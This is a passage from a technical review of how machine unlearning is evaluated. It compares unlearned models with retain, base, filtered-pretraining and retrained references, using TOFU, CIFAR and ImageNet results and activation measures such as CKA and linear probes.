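The retain model nevertheless gets some of these questions right. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, using the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set. GPT-4o judged whether each response revealed the information to be forgotten, and the majority of five verdicts decided the result. Information that one could infer or guess from the question alone was not supposed to count. The retain model revealed forgotten information in 95 of the 400 responses (23.75 per cent), compared with 98.25 per cent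 for the original model.

One question in TOFU is what inspiration the invented author Elvin Mammadov drew from his home city, Baku. The correct answer is the city's rich culture, history and bustling life. The retain model, which had never seen this answer, mentioned a rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere. Kim and colleagues attribute such matches to biases that the model picked up from the rest of the data. This is plausible, since GPT-4 wrote all 200 profiles and they probably share its habits.

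The example also suggests that 23.75 per cent overestimates real knowledge. Anyone asked to invent an answer about a writer from Baku might come up with something similar, so GPT-4o appears to have counted some guesses that the definition was meant to exclude. But the figure is still the right standard for other models judged in the same way.

Kim and colleagues also wrote indirect questions, which do not name the author. One asks about the career of the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books. The table shows how often four of the models revealed forgotten information.

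| Model | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Retain | 23.75% | 3.60% |
| After NPO | 8.50% | 3.15% |
| After RMU | 4.00% | 14.55% |

RMU's 4 per cent on direct questions is a good result if the aim is to reveal as little as possible. But a model that never saw the data would have guessed right more often, so the low score is a sign that RMU has gone too far if the aim is to resemble such a model. On indirect questions, RMU reveals almost as much as the original model did. NPO is close to the retain model on indirect questions but well below it on direct ones.

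Kim and colleagues conclude that equivalence to a retain model is not a sufficient goal, and their own system checks and rewrites answers with the aim of revealing less than a retain model would. That is reasonable for a product that must protect confidential information. For measuring ignorance, however, the retain model's guesses are part of the standard. Its activations for a question about a removed author probably also reflect what it has learned about TOFU authors in general, which an unlearned model should keep too.

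A retain model can stand for a model never trained on the forgotten data only if its base model was not trained on that data either. This matters little with invented authors, but it would matter with a real book. If the base model's pretraining data included the *Harry Potter* novels, fine-tuning it on everything except those novels would not produce a model that had never been trained on them.

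### The base model

The base model is the model before fine-tuning. It needs no extra training, and it has never seen any of TOFU's fictional authors. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 100 TOFU questions without fine-tuning them on the benchmark, and all ten scored zero. These models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to follow requests, so they were not strictly base models.

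The assumption that only fine-tuning can teach a model about these authors is safest for models older than the benchmark. TOFU has been public since 2024, so the web data used to train some later models may include it. The zero scores suggest that any such exposure gave these ten models no usable knowledge.

The contrast with the retain model's 23.75 per cent is striking, but the tests are not directly comparable because the models and questions differ, and a judge looking for revealed information is more lenient than a test of correct answers. Some difference is to be expected, since fine-tuning on 180 authors teaches a model what TOFU questions look like and what kind of answer usually follows, which an untouched model has not learned.

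The base model is the wrong target for unlearning 20 of the 200 TOFU authors because matching it corresponds to forgetting all 200, along with the style of the answers. An unlearned model whose activations matched the base model's on every question would have lost the retain set as well. If they matched only on the forget set, the model would process questions about the removed authors as if it had never seen a TOFU question, which the retain model does not do.

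The base model can still help interpret a score. If its CKA with the retain model on the forget set is 0.7, the remaining difference of 0.3 comes from fine-tuning unrelated to the removed authors. An unlearned model that also scores 0.7 might have lost too much of its general fine-tuning, or it might still hold the forgotten facts. Comparing it with the base model and the original model would help tell these cases apart.

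### Models pretrained on filtered data

For knowledge that a language model acquires in pretraining, the proper reference is a model pretrained without it. Peleg and colleagues consider this ideal but too expensive, so they use invented authors as a substitute. But some such models exist. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text that could help with biological weapons and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest.

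O'Brien and colleagues' filter flags every training document that contains at least two technical terms from a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. The strong version removes every flagged document, which came to 8.42 per cent of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. The weak version does the same in the main part, but in the final stage it removes only the flagged documents that a classifier judges dangerous, which came to 4.96 per cent of documents in that stage. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a baseline model of the same design on the same amount of unfiltered text.

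The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to assess each possible answer separately. Their performance outside biology was not noticeably worse. When trained further on the topic, they acquired the knowledge much more slowly than models with other safeguards.

In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, these models are references for removing a concept. They would be poor references for untraining a specific set of documents, because the filter removed far more text than an ordinary forget set contains. It also removed more than the concept. Judging by the figures for the final stage, the classifier would have kept nearly half of the text that the strong filter removed there. A filtered model's activations for biology texts may therefore differ from the baseline's partly because it has read less ordinary biology. Because the filter relies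 on keywords, it may also have missed some dangerous text.

One of O'Brien and colleagues' experiments shows that a model that lacks knowledge in this sense can still understand a text on the subject. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Models treated with circuit breaking, a method that pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original directions, often failed even though the abstract contained the answer.

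The choice of inputs matters as well as the choice of reference model. Comparing activations on passages from the forget set partly measures how well each model processes the text. A model trained on filtered data should process such a passage much like any other difficult text, while a method like circuit breaking or RMU disrupts the processing itself. Questions that do not contain the answer are a better test of what knowledge a model retains.

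O'Brien and colleagues recommend their models as a test-bed for unlearning. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the project, lists 18 models in the suite on its page for the baseline, *deep ignorance unfiltered*. They include the baseline, models trained on filtered data and models with other safeguards. More than 100 saved versions from earlier points in training are also available. A researcher could apply an unlearning method to the baseline and measure whether its activations move towards those of a filtered model. Comparing the weakly and strongly filtered models would give a rough idea of how much two ignorant models differ.

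The *Deep Ignorance* models trained without the dangerous data are the best available reference for removing dangerous knowledge from a language model, but no one appears to have published a comparison of their activations with those of unlearned models. *Deep Ignorance* itself compares how the models answer questions and respond to attacks, but not their activations.

### Does a single target exist?

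All of this assumes there is a definite model, or range of models, that unlearning should match. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) challenge this assumption for models trained in stages, as nearly all language models now are. A developer might first teach a model to follow instructions, then add specialist knowledge, then train it to refuse dangerous requests. The order of the stages affects the final weights, but an unlearning method usually has no information about that order.

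Yu and colleagues study what they call local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are local in their basic forms. Their theorem concerns gradient ascent on a linear regression model with more parameters than training examples. Two copies of the model train on the same two datasets in opposite orders. At each stage, a penalty keeps the weights close to where the previous stage left them. As a result, the two copies almost certainly end up with different weights.

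Both copies then unlearn the same forget set. Let X be the table of its k inputs, y their labels, and η the step size. One step of gradient ascent changes the weights θ to

θ + (2η/k) · Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

Subtracting one copy's update from the other's cancels the labels. If Δ₀ is the difference between the two sets of weights at the start, the difference after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + (2η/k) · XᵀX)ᵗ Δ₀

where I is the identity matrix. Any part of the difference that is perpendicular to all the forget inputs stays the same. Any part that lies along them grows by a constant factor at every step. With a single forget input of length 1 and a step size of 0.05, the factor is 1.1, so after 50 steps that part of the difference is about 117 times as large.

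The theorem shows that the two copies' predictions on test data diverge in the same way. Let d be the average squared difference between their predictions. After enough steps,

d ≥ C · (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

where C and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data, the step size and the initial difference. If both copies were within a distance ε of the same retrained model, d could not be larger than 4ε. Once it is, at least one of them has missed the target.

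Two features of this set-up make the theorem less damaging than it sounds. First, gradient ascent is unstable even for one model. In the example with a factor of 1.1, the error on the forget set also grows by 10 per cent at every step, so a single copy would eventually move away from any fixed target, whatever its history. In practice, developers stop long before that. Second, retraining could also follow two different orders. Without the forget set, training on A then B would generally produce a different model from training on B then A, so each copy could have its own target.

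Yu and colleagues largely avoid both problems in their experiments with language models. They fine-tuned five base models, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-14B, on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They kept the first three in the same order and placed the refusals first, second, third or last. They then made each model unlearn the refusals in a single pass through the forget set. Without the refusal stage, all four training sequences are the same, so the four versions of each base model share one retraining target.

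The table shows some gradient ascent results. The forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of a set of refusal phrases, so a higher score means more forgetting. The other columns show the percentage-point change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Position of the refusals | Forget score, Llama-3.1-8B | Maths, Llama-2-13B | Maths, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
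| First | 14.9 | +12.1 | +5.9 |
| Second | 7.2 | +19.3 | −7.5 |
| Third | 8.2 | +18.7 | −22.5 |
| Last | 2.9 | +36.2 | +0.7 |

The change in accuracy varies across the four orderings by 24 points for Llama-2-13B and 28 points for Qwen2.5-14B, but by only about 6 points for Llama-3.1-8B with SimNPO. In 13 of the 15 combinations of base model and method, forgetting was slowest when the model had only just learned the refusals.

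These figures are changes in accuracy, so they do not show where the models ended up. If the four versions differed in accuracy before unlearning, different changes could have brought them closer together. Better evidence comes from Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each, Yu and colleagues found two versions that made nearly identical predictions on both the refusals and the retained material before unlearning, but diverged within a few steps once it began. The two versions therefore already differed in a way that affected unlearning but did not show in their outputs.

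Yu and colleagues did not train the retrained model, so their experiments do not show how far any version was from it. They ran Qwen2.5-1.5B with four random seeds, and the paths were consistent in the first few steps but less so later. They ran each larger model only once.

A smaller experiment suggests that order also affects how deeply a model forgets. Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B two differently worded compliant answers and a refusal for each of 40 unsafe requests, in all six possible orders. They then used gradient ascent to remove one of the two compliant wordings. In four of the orders, only that wording became less likely. In the two orders where the model had learned the removed wording first, the other compliant wording became less likely too.

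The theorem and experiments cover only methods that rely on forget-set gradients alone. Yu and colleagues make no claim about the many methods, including SCRUB and RMU, that also train on the retain set to preserve the model's other abilities. They also don't cover training procedures designed in advance to make later removal possible.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, but they start with identical models trained on different data, whereas Yu and colleagues start with different models trained on the same data. Consider a simple learner that outputs the smallest point labelled positive. If one dataset has positive points at 3, 5 and 10, and another has them at 3, 9 and 10, both produce the model "3". Retraining without the point at 3 gives 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. A method that receives only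 the model and the point to be forgotten has the same input in both cases, so it cannot determine which answer is right.

Radić and colleagues prove that such cases arise for several standard learners, including support vector machines (a classic type of classifier), for which the two retraining targets can be arbitrarily far apart. The only ways to avoid this are to store more information about the training data in the model or to give the unlearning method access to that data. These are worst-case results for simple learners, so they do not show how often a neural network would have this problem.

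Neither argument rules out using a retrained model as the target for evaluating unlearning. In Radić and colleagues' example, each dataset has one right answer, and anyone who has the remaining points can find it. Likewise, a researcher who knows the training data and the order of the stages can retrain the model, or several copies with different random seeds, and compare activations with those. This is fairly simple in the standard TOFU set-up, because the model learns about all the authors in a single stage of fine-tuning. If a downloaded model's developer has not disclosed how it was trained, researchers cannot tell which retrained model would be the right one and need other kinds of evidence.

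## Do unlearned image classifiers come to resemble retrained ones?

Retrained models differ somewhat from one another, so the fair standard for an unlearned model is the similarity between retrained models, not a score of 1. Several studies of image classifiers compare each unlearned model with a single retrained one and do not measure how similar retrained models are to each other. Yong and colleagues retrained ten models to find the normal range of similarity, and the models produced by all seven unlearning methods they tested fell outside it on the forget set.

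### Ten retrained models as a yardstick

Yong and colleagues used ResNet-18 and removed the airplanes from CIFAR-10. Training the ten reference models took just under an hour in total on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so calibration takes little compute at this scale.

The ten models form 45 pairs. For each similarity measure, the test has four steps:

1. Compute the measure for the pairs and take the interval the results cover as the normal range.
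2. Draw ten models at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and compute the range again. Do this 10,000 times.
3. Count how often the unlearned model's score falls outside the range.
4. If that happens at least 95 per cent of the time, the verdict is "detected", meaning that the model differs from retrained ones. If it happens at most 5 per cent of the time, the verdict is "no signature". Anything in between is "inconclusive".

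A verdict of "no signature" does not certify that a model has forgotten. It means only that this measure found no difference.

As a check, Yong and colleagues put an eleventh retrained model through the same test. It got "no signature" on five of the six measures and "inconclusive" on the sixth, where it fell outside the range 18 per cent of the time. This is reassuring, but a single model gives little evidence of how often the test would wrongly flag a retrained one.

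The seven methods include SCRUB, SSD and the relabelling method that many papers call "amnesiac". Boundary Shrink shifts the classifier's decision boundaries so that forget-set images fall into other classes. UNSIR damages the weights associated with the forgotten class by training on specially made noise, then repairs the model with retain-set images. The last two are versions of POUR, Le and colleagues' method, which removes the direction associated with the forgotten class from the activations. POUR-P calculates this removal at the penultimate layer, while POUR-D trains the network to produce such activations itself.

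| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Forget-set CKA | Retain-set CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range for retrained pairs | – | – | 0.777–0.836 | 0.914–0.936 |
| Eleventh retrained model | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 0.630 | 0.891 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.627 | 0.915 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
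| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 84.3% | 0.443 | 0.750 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| UNSIR | 0% | 27.6% | 0.017 | 0.044 |

Each model's CKA score is an average over the ten retrained models. On the forget set, the original model scores 0.580 and a retrained model scores 0.800. POUR-D closes about 23 per cent of that gap and SSD about 10 per cent. SCRUB, Boundary Shrink, the amnesiac method and UNSIR all leave the model less similar to the retrained ones than it was before unlearning.

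The score of 0.800 means that networks never trained on an airplane still represent largely the same airplanes as similar to one another. Presumably they sort them by their likeness to birds, ships and the other classes they were trained on. The amnesiac method trains the model to give each airplane a random wrong label, which probably explains its score of 0.087. Two unrelated sets of random activations of this size would score about the same.

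The retain-set scores are much less informative because the original model is already within the normal range on them. Removing one class in ten hardly affects how a network arranges the other nine, so a method can do well on the retain set by changing very little. The only two "inconclusive" verdicts on unlearned models were for POUR-P on retain-set measures, and all the others were "detected".

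Yong and colleagues present SCRUB, SSD and the amnesiac method as cases where the outputs look right but the activations do not. The outputs do look right on accuracy, but less so on membership inference, where the attack scored 26.3 per cent on the retrained model, 40.2 on SCRUB, 4.9 on SSD and 4.2 on the amnesiac method. Yong and colleagues count lower scores as better, but the target is the retrained model's score, and all three methods miss it by a wide margin. A more careful look at the outputs would therefore have revealed part of the problem.

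Repeat experiments used CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (small pictures in 200 classes), with a larger ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. Forget-set CKA again stayed below the retrained standard, but these runs had only one retrained model for reference, so the normal variation between retrained models is unknown. Some methods also failed on accuracy. After unlearning with SCRUB, ResNet-50 still classified 68 per cent of the forgotten CIFAR-100 class correctly, and SSD's accuracy on the retained TinyImageNet data fell to 23 per cent.

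### How far the activations move, and in which direction

CKA ignores the average activation, so Yong and colleagues also measured how unlearning shifts it. The table gives the cosine between this shift and the one retraining produces, where 1 means the same direction, and the length of the unlearning shift as a multiple of the retraining shift.

| Model | Forget set: cosine | Forget set: length | Retain set: cosine | Retain set: length |
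|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh retrained model | 0.956 | – | 0.543 | – |
| SCRUB | 0.925 | 1.07 | −0.280 | 4.58 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.884 | 1.17 | −0.281 | 4.61 |
| SSD | 0.884 | 1.31 | −0.336 | 2.61 |
| POUR-D | 0.849 | 1.10 | 0.064 | 1.19 |
| POUR-P | 0.816 | 1.09 | 0.401 | 0.76 |
| Amnesiac | 0.767 | 1.61 | 0.278 | 1.78 |
| UNSIR | 0.703 | 1.74 | 0.144 | 7.28 |

The lengths are approximate. They come from a separate calculation that gives somewhat different cosines (for example, 0.432 instead of 0.278 for the amnesiac method on the retain set). Yong and colleagues do not explain the difference.

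SCRUB moves the average airplane representation almost exactly as far as retraining does and in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.925, just below the normal range of 0.934 to 0.960. But its forget-set CKA is lower than the original model's. The cosine depends only on the average, while CKA depends only on how the images are arranged around it. So SCRUB moves the airplanes as a group to roughly the right place but arranges them differently than retraining does.

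On the retain set, SCRUB, SSD and Boundary Shrink move the average activation at an angle of about 106 to 110 degrees to retraining's movement, so mostly sideways and slightly backwards. Retrained models show a milder version of the contrast between the forget and retain sets that Yong and colleagues treat as a typical failure of unlearning. The retrained models agree closely with one another on the forget set (0.956) but only moderately on the retain set (0.543). Retraining probably moves the average retain-set activation very little. If so, chance has a large effect on the direction, and even a movement 4.6 times as large may be small. SCRUB's retain accuracy of 99 per cent suggests that its movement did no harm.

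Yong and colleagues then split the activations into a part along the direction of retraining and a part perpendicular to it. In every unlearned model, forget-set CKA was lower along that direction than in the perpendicular part. This could happen for any direction, because the part along it has one number per picture and the perpendicular part has the equivalent of 511. They therefore repeated the split with 100 random directions and with the 45 directions that separate pairs of retrained models.

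With these controls, the result is clear only for the original model and the two versions of POUR, whose similarity to the retrained models was unusually low along the direction of retraining and unusually high elsewhere. SSD was about as similar along that direction as along a typical random one, and SCRUB showed no special mismatch there either. The amnesiac method and UNSIR scored below 0.1 both along the direction and elsewhere. The claim in the paper's abstract that mismatches tend to lie along retraining-related directions therefore fits some methods much better than others. POUR's mismatch follows the same pattern as the original model's, which suggests that POUR moves the activations part of the way toward those of the retrained models and leaves the rest as it was.

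### A retrained model can still tell airplanes apart

Yong and colleagues also tested activations with a linear probe. They froze each network, trained a new output layer on all ten classes with their true labels, and measured what share of airplanes it recognised. The new layer recognised 98.2 per cent using the original model's activations and 45.1 per cent using the retrained model's, which is still well above the roughly 10 per cent expected from guessing.

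A network that was never trained on airplanes but has learned about wings, sky and metal from other pictures will still respond to airplanes in a fairly consistent way, and a new output layer can learn to use that response. The target for an unlearned model on this test is about 45 per cent. A much lower score could mean that the unlearning method damaged features the retrained model learned from other classes.

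SCRUB's probe accuracy on airplanes was 46.0 per cent, nearly the same as retraining, and its accuracy on the other nine classes was 98.1 per cent. SCRUB does very well by this test, but its CKA is well outside the normal range. The probe measures how easily a straight boundary can separate airplanes from everything else, while forget-set CKA compares how the airplanes are arranged among themselves, so two models can be equally poor at separating the airplanes and still arrange them quite differently. The other methods that kept the rest of the model intact left the airplanes easier to separate, with probe accuracies of 70.2 per cent for SSD and POUR-D, 74.7 per cent for the amnesiac method and 83.4 per cent for POUR-P.

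The target also depends on the experiment. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, ran a similar probe on models retrained without one class and got 77.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 85.2 per cent on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is higher than the original model's 75.0 per cent on the same class, though it rests on only 100 test images. The training of the networks and of the probes may both have contributed to the difference from 45 per cent, so a probe score is meaningful only when compared with a retrained model's score from the same study.

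### Shared starting weights

All the CIFAR-10 models in the study by Yong and colleagues started from the same weights, pretrained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has no airplane class, so the retrained models still count as never having learned that class. But the shared starting weights probably make the models more alike than networks trained from separate random weights, which may raise and narrow the normal range of similarity.

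It is less clear how this affects the verdicts. With separate starting weights, the retrained models would probably be less similar to one another and their scores might vary more, making it easier for an unlearned model to fall within the range. But the original model also shared those starting weights, so its similarity to the retrained models would probably drop too, as would that of every unlearned model derived from it. Le and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 and a slightly modified ResNet-18, and their original model's forget-set CKA with the retrained one was only 0.26, compared with 0.58 here. Starting weights may account for part of that difference. Testing whether the seven methods still fall outside the range would require a new set of retrained models with independent starting weights.

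### Removing a hundred classes from ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is small by current standards. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, used the much larger ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. They applied nine unlearning methods to a ResNet-50 to remove 100 randomly chosen classes, then compared activations on three other datasets: household and office objects, bird species, and a mix of photographs, paintings and sketches.

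Gradient ascent, random relabelling and SalUn, which changes only the weights most important to the forget set, badly damaged the model. Their average CKA with the retrained model was below 0.1, and their retain accuracy was 11 to 20 per cent, compared with 76 per cent after retraining. The other methods kept most of the model's accuracy. Of these, pseudo-labelling and DUCK came closest to retraining. Pseudo-labelling relabels each forget-set picture as the remaining class to which the original model assigns the highest probability, and DUCK moves each picture's activations towards the nearest wrong class. Both reduced forget accuracy to about 1 per cent. Their average CKA with the retrained model was 0.869 and 0.863 respectively, compared with 0.846 for the original model.

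All nine methods produced models more similar to the original than to the retrained one. Kim and colleagues treat this as a sign of failure, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because an unlearned model begins as a copy of the original, while the retrained ResNet-50 was trained from scratch. We should expect an unlearned model to end up closer to the retrained one only if retrained models are more similar to each other than to the original. In the CIFAR-10 study, they were much more similar to each other on the forget set (0.80 against 0.58) but only slightly more on the retain set (0.926 against 0.916). Kim and colleagues did not compare two retrained models, so we can't tell whether a score of 0.869 is close to the best possible or well short of it.

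They noticed that their original and retrained models were very similar, with a CKA of 0.88. ImageNet has many related classes, so a network that loses one breed of dog can learn much the same features from the others. They therefore designed a harder test, which removes the ImageNet classes most similar to one of the other collections. For the bird collection, the forget set presumably includes most of ImageNet's birds.

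The harder test also gives evidence that does not depend on CKA. Kim and colleagues classified each picture in a set of 200 bird species by a majority vote among the five labelled pictures with the most similar activations. The table shows the results after removing 100 or 300 of the most bird-like classes.

| Model | CKA with retrained, 100 removed | CKA with retrained, 300 removed | Bird accuracy, 100 removed | Bird accuracy, 300 removed |
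|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.697 | 0.596 | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.750 | 0.668 | 37.3% | 35.8% |
| DUCK | 0.782 | 0.722 | 33.6% | 32.7% |
| Retrained | – | – | 23.9% | 14.0% |

After pseudo-labelling, the model's accuracy on the removed classes (forget accuracy) is 1 per cent or less, but its activations still distinguish bird species far better than those of a network retrained without these classes. With 300 classes removed, bird accuracy using the activations is 35.8 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent after retraining. This gap is much too large to be due to random seeds. When Kim and colleagues removed random classes, the retrained model's bird accuracy varied by only about 0.3 points over repeated runs.

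They also repeated the random-class test with two newer architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin, and found similar patterns. However, those networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset that includes the ImageNet-1K classes, so even the retrained versions had already learned from images of the "forgotten" classes. The ResNet-50 results do not have this problem.

### Changing the last layer instead of the activations

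Kim and colleagues ran each method twice, once on the whole network and once on its last layer alone. For several methods, the two versions had similar activations and accuracy. They suggest that the activations change so little because unlearning can meet its training objective by adjusting the last layer, without much need to reorganise the earlier ones.

Gao and colleagues describe the same shortcut geometrically. In a fully trained classifier, each class's row of output weights tends to point in the same direction as that class's average activation minus the overall average. They found that unlearning mostly preserves this alignment for the retained classes but breaks it for the forgotten one. They call this feature–classifier misalignment, using "features" to mean activations.

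A simple example shows why turning one row of weights is enough. In an idealised ten-class classifier, the class averages are ten vectors of length 1, and the dot product of any two is −1/9. Each class's weights equal its average. Now reverse the weights of the forgotten class and leave everything else alone. The scores are then:

| Picture | Score for its own class | Score for the forgotten class | Score for each other class |
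|---|---|---|---|
| From the forgotten class | −1 | −1 | −1/9 |
| From a retained class | 1 | 1/9 | −1/9 |

The classifier never chooses the forgotten class, because another class always scores higher, but it still classifies every retained image correctly. Its accuracy on the forgotten class falls from 100 per cent to zero without any change in the activations. Gao and colleagues prove a result of this kind for idealised classifiers. They confirm it by running existing unlearning methods on the last layer alone, which gave about the same accuracies as running them on the whole network.

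They also conclude from their linear probes that the hidden information largely survives unlearning, but their own figures for retrained models support a more qualified conclusion. The table shows probe accuracy on the forgotten classes for some of the methods they tested. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class removed | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
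|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |

With one class removed from CIFAR-100, every method scores below the retrained model, so the high probe accuracy is not evidence that the unlearned models retain anything from training on that class. With one class removed from CIFAR-10, random labels and SalUn leave clear traces but SCRUB and NegGrad+ do not. The evidence against unlearning is strongest with 20 classes removed from Tiny-ImageNet, where the retrained model scores 30 per cent and the four methods score 55 to 58 per cent. This fits the results on ImageNet. A network can easily make up for one missing class with features learned from the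 others, but this is harder when many classes are missing, and what the unlearned model has kept then becomes visible.

Gao and colleagues propose a classifier in which each class's output weights are set equal to its average activation. An unlearning method then can't succeed by changing the output weights alone and has to change the activations. They report that this lowers probe accuracy on the forgotten classes and keeps accuracy on the retained classes high. However, lowering probe accuracy is an improvement only until it reaches the retrained model's level, and on CIFAR-100 with one class removed, ordinary methods are already below that level.

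### Measuring what remains relative to retraining

Jeon and colleagues, who showed how well a model can do on the usual tests after a change to its last layer alone, devised an index that takes the retrained model's score into account. The Information Difference Index estimates how much a network's activations reveal about whether a picture belongs to the forget set (their mutual information with that label), and places the result on a scale set by the other two models:

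index = (information in unlearned − information in retrained) / (information in original − information in retrained)

A value of 0 means the activations contain as much information as a retrained model's, and 1 means they contain as much as the original model's. A negative value means they contain less than a retrained model's, so the unlearned model still differs from a retrained one. A model with only its last layer changed scores 1 because its earlier activations are the same as the original's.

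In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) computed the index for nine existing unlearning methods, each used to remove 100 random ImageNet classes. The absolute values ranged from 0.40 to 0.87. COLA, which Jeon and colleagues themselves proposed, had the highest value even though its forget accuracy was zero. Pseudo-labelling scored 0.78 and DUCK 0.54, so both retained much of the excess information.

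The index accounts for the fact that retrained models also have readable activations, but it measures only the amount of information, not its arrangement. It can also fall because a method has damaged the network. SalUn had the third-lowest value (0.42) of the methods compared, but its retain accuracy was only 40 per cent.

### Methods designed to change the activations

Some newer methods act on the activations directly. POUR starts from the same idealised geometry as the example above. Le and colleagues take the weight vector w of the forgotten class and remove the part of each activation h that lies along it:

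h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

In an idealised ten-class classifier, POUR moves every picture of the forgotten class to the origin, where the remaining nine classes are equally likely. The averages of those nine classes remain evenly spaced, and after rescaling their dot products are −1/8, as in an idealised classifier trained on nine classes. Le and colleagues prove that in this idealised case the retained classes match those of a retrained model up to a rotation. But a retrained model would more naturally spread out the forgotten pictures, putting some airplanes near the birds and others near the ships.

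This may explain why the linear probe identified the forgotten class so easily after POUR-P. Suppose a new output layer gives each retained class a weight vector equal to that class's average feature vector, and gives the forgotten class a constant score of 1/2. A retained picture scores 1 for its own class, and a forgotten picture scores 0 for all nine retained classes. The layer identifies both correctly because the forgotten pictures' new position is still separate from those of the retained classes.

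In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Le and colleagues, POUR-D's forget-set CKA with the retrained model was 0.31, the highest among the methods that use only the forget set, compared with 0.26 for the original model. On CIFAR-100, POUR-D scored 0.57, slightly below the original's 0.60. Continuing to train the original on the retain set gave a much higher score of 0.63 on CIFAR-10, with a forget accuracy of zero, but did no better than POUR-D on CIFAR-100. This method needs the retain set, while POUR-D is designed to work without it.

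Le and colleagues also report a version of their Representation Unlearning Score for cases where no retrained model is available. It rewards low similarity to the original model on the forget set and high similarity on the retain set. On CIFAR-10, POUR-D scored 0.85 and the retrained model scored 0.84. By this measure, POUR-D did as well as retraining, but a direct comparison of the two models' forget-set activations gave a similarity of only 0.31. The two results can differ because this version of the score compares each model only with the original, and two models can be equally dissimilar to the original without resembling each other.

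Erase at the Core goes further in changing the activations. Lee and colleagues attach small extra networks at several depths. At each depth, training pulls the activations of forget-set pictures towards those of retain-set pictures while also requiring correct answers on the retain set, with deeper layers weighted more heavily. On ImageNet the method's information index was 0.05, close to a retrained model's and far better than any other tested method's. On CIFAR-100 with ten classes removed, it was 0.29, again the best.

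The CKA results are harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues measured similarity to the original model and counted lower scores as better. On the ImageNet forget set, Erase at the Core scored 0.39 and the retrained model scored 0.86, so Erase at the Core moved the model much further from the original than retraining would have. With about 5,000 test images and 2,048 features, ordinary CKA could give completely unrelated activations a score of up to about 0.29, so the unlearned model may retain little of the original's representational structure. If the goal is to resemble a retrained model, DUCK's 0.90 and COLA's 0.89 are better scores because they are closer to 0.86.

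This choice also affects the overall ranking. Lee and colleagues combine nine results, including 100 minus the CKA percentage, into a harmonic mean. Erase at the Core ranks first with 85.8. Applying the same formula to their figures for the retrained model gives 57.3, which would rank that model behind Erase at the Core and three other methods, including SalUn. A score that ranks SalUn's damaged model above the retrained one cannot measure closeness to retraining. It makes more sense if the aim is instead to erase as much as possible.

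Comparing activations is a less fair test of an unlearning method when the method's training directly rewards a good result. Erase at the Core pushes forget-set images away from their old neighbours, so low similarity to the original model mainly shows that the training worked as designed. Its good score on the information index is somewhat more meaningful because the index penalises overshooting in either direction, but mixing forgotten images with retained ones is also a direct way to lower the index. Similarity to a retrained model is a more independent test of both methods, because neither uses a retrained model in training.

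A similarity score is no longer an independent check if researchers also use it to choose a method's settings. Kim and colleagues chose the number of training rounds partly by a combined score that includes CKA with the retrained model. This was a reasonable way to give every method its best chance, but it makes their figures slightly optimistic, because in practice no retrained model would be available for tuning. The audit by Yong and colleagues is a stricter test of POUR because a separate group ran it and used its own retrained models. POUR-D came closer to the retrained models on the forget set than any other method, but was still "detected" on all six measures.

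## What have activation comparisons found in language models?

Most activation studies of language models compare the unlearned model with the original, because retraining a language model from scratch costs too much. In the most extensive of these studies, Xu and colleagues found that a language model's activations can stay almost the same while its accuracy falls, and that brief further training often restores the accuracy. They conclude that unlearning usually suppresses information without erasing it. Their relearning experiments support this conclusion better than their activation measurements do.

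### Original, unlearned and relearned models

Xu and colleagues worked mainly with two open models. They trained Yi-6B to forget research paper abstracts and GitHub code, and Qwen-2.5-7B to forget mathematics problems. Their six main methods were gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set, NPO with and without that penalty, and training on random labels.

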